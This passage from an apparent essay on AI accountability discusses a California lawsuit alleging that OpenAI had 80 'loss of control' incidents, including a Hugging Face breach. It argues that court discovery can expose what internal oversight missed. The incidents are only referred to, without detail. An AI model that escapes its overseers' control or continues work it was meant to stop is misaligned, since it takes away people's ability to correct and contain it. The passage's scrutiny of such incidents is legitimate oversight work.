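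Courts can compel more disclosure than any of these assessors can. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if the case continues far enough, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages and question employees and executives under oath, whether or not OpenAI has put them on an approved list.

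A lawsuit is a slow and adversarial way to find out whether people did their job. Witnesses will have lawyers, legal advice will stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before anyone testifies. It might be 2028 before an on-call responder explains under oath why a run continued on 27 June 2026.
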